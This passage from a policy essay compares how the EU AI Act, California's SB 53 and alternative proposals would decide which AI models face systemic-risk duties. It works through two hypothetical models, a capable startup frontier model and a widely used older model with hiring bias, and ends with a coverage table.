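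A separate rule would then select the models subject to Article 55. It could use training compute, benchmark results, release date or the size of the provider. The legislature could say openly that it had exempted some risky models to spare small companies or to concentrate on the worst cases. One possible criterion comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition would settle how far behind the leader a model can be, which the AI Act leaves open, but models would still leave the class as their rivals improved.

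Hacker and colleagues also want providers to examine models and platforms together. A platform would assess how an AI feature changes its existing risks, and the model's provider would assess how the platform changes the model's risks. Both would also look for risks that arise only from the combination. For example, a search engine that adds AI summaries would have to consider how many more people might see and believe a false answer.

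The separation would end the disputes over "specific to" and the market, but others would remain because the four criteria have no cutoffs. For example, a cyberattack that empties thousands of bank accounts is large and may spread, but the banks can repay their customers, so it is unclear how irreversible the harm is. A broader definition would also give each covered provider more to assess. If each additional risk cost €500,000 a year to examine, adding discrimination, false information and environmental damage would cost each provider another €1.5 million a year.

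### Two models under each rule

Hacker and colleagues warn in the introduction to their paper that a definition based only on compute may miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure and catch large models that few people use. Two hypothetical models illustrate how the alternative definitions handle this problem.

A startup has just released a frontier model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It matches the leading models and can attack poorly defended networks on its own. Only 300 businesses use it. The startup's revenue is $40 million, and it spent $600 million on AI research and development last year.

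A large technology company still sells a model from early 2024 that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Newer models are far more capable, but 60,000 businesses in the EU use this one, many of them to rank job applicants, and its rankings are biased against women. The company's revenue is $50 billion, and it spends $8 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Rule | Startup's frontier model | Large company's older model |
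|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Covered | Not covered, unless the Commission designates it for its reach |
| SB 53 | Covered, with lighter duties | Not covered |
| Company spending above $1 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Separate definition of risk; duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Not covered, although its risk is systemic |
| Separate definition of risk; duties above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10,000 business users | Covered | Covered |

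The older model meets the AI Act's presumption about reach, but that alone would not classify it as a model with systemic risk. SB 53 would leave the model out even if the company also had newer models above 10²⁶ FLOP, because the company's framework would have to cover only the newer ones. Bias in hiring also falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

The spending test does not depend on either company's model, so if the two companies exchanged models, it would cover the frontier model and miss the older one. Coverage also would not guarantee that anyone examined the biased rankings. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with the novel dangers of the most advanced AI, so a law that followed their approach might require the large company to report on cyberattacks and deception but not on hiring.

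Separating the definition from the scope does not by itself bring in the older model either, as the two versions in the table show, but it does require the legislature to decide whether to include such models, rather than excluding them through the definition. This makes it the most useful of the three changes for the EU, which could keep the compute threshold and add a second threshold for reach.

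A reach threshold of 10,000 business users would probably also cover popular models that pose little risk, and providers of older models would waste money testing for dangers that only newer models pose. The EU could reduce that waste by basing a provider's duties on why its model is covered. A large company with a widely used older model would then have to test it for bias but not for help with nerve agents, while a startup with a newer model would have to test for cyberattacks even if it had only one customer.
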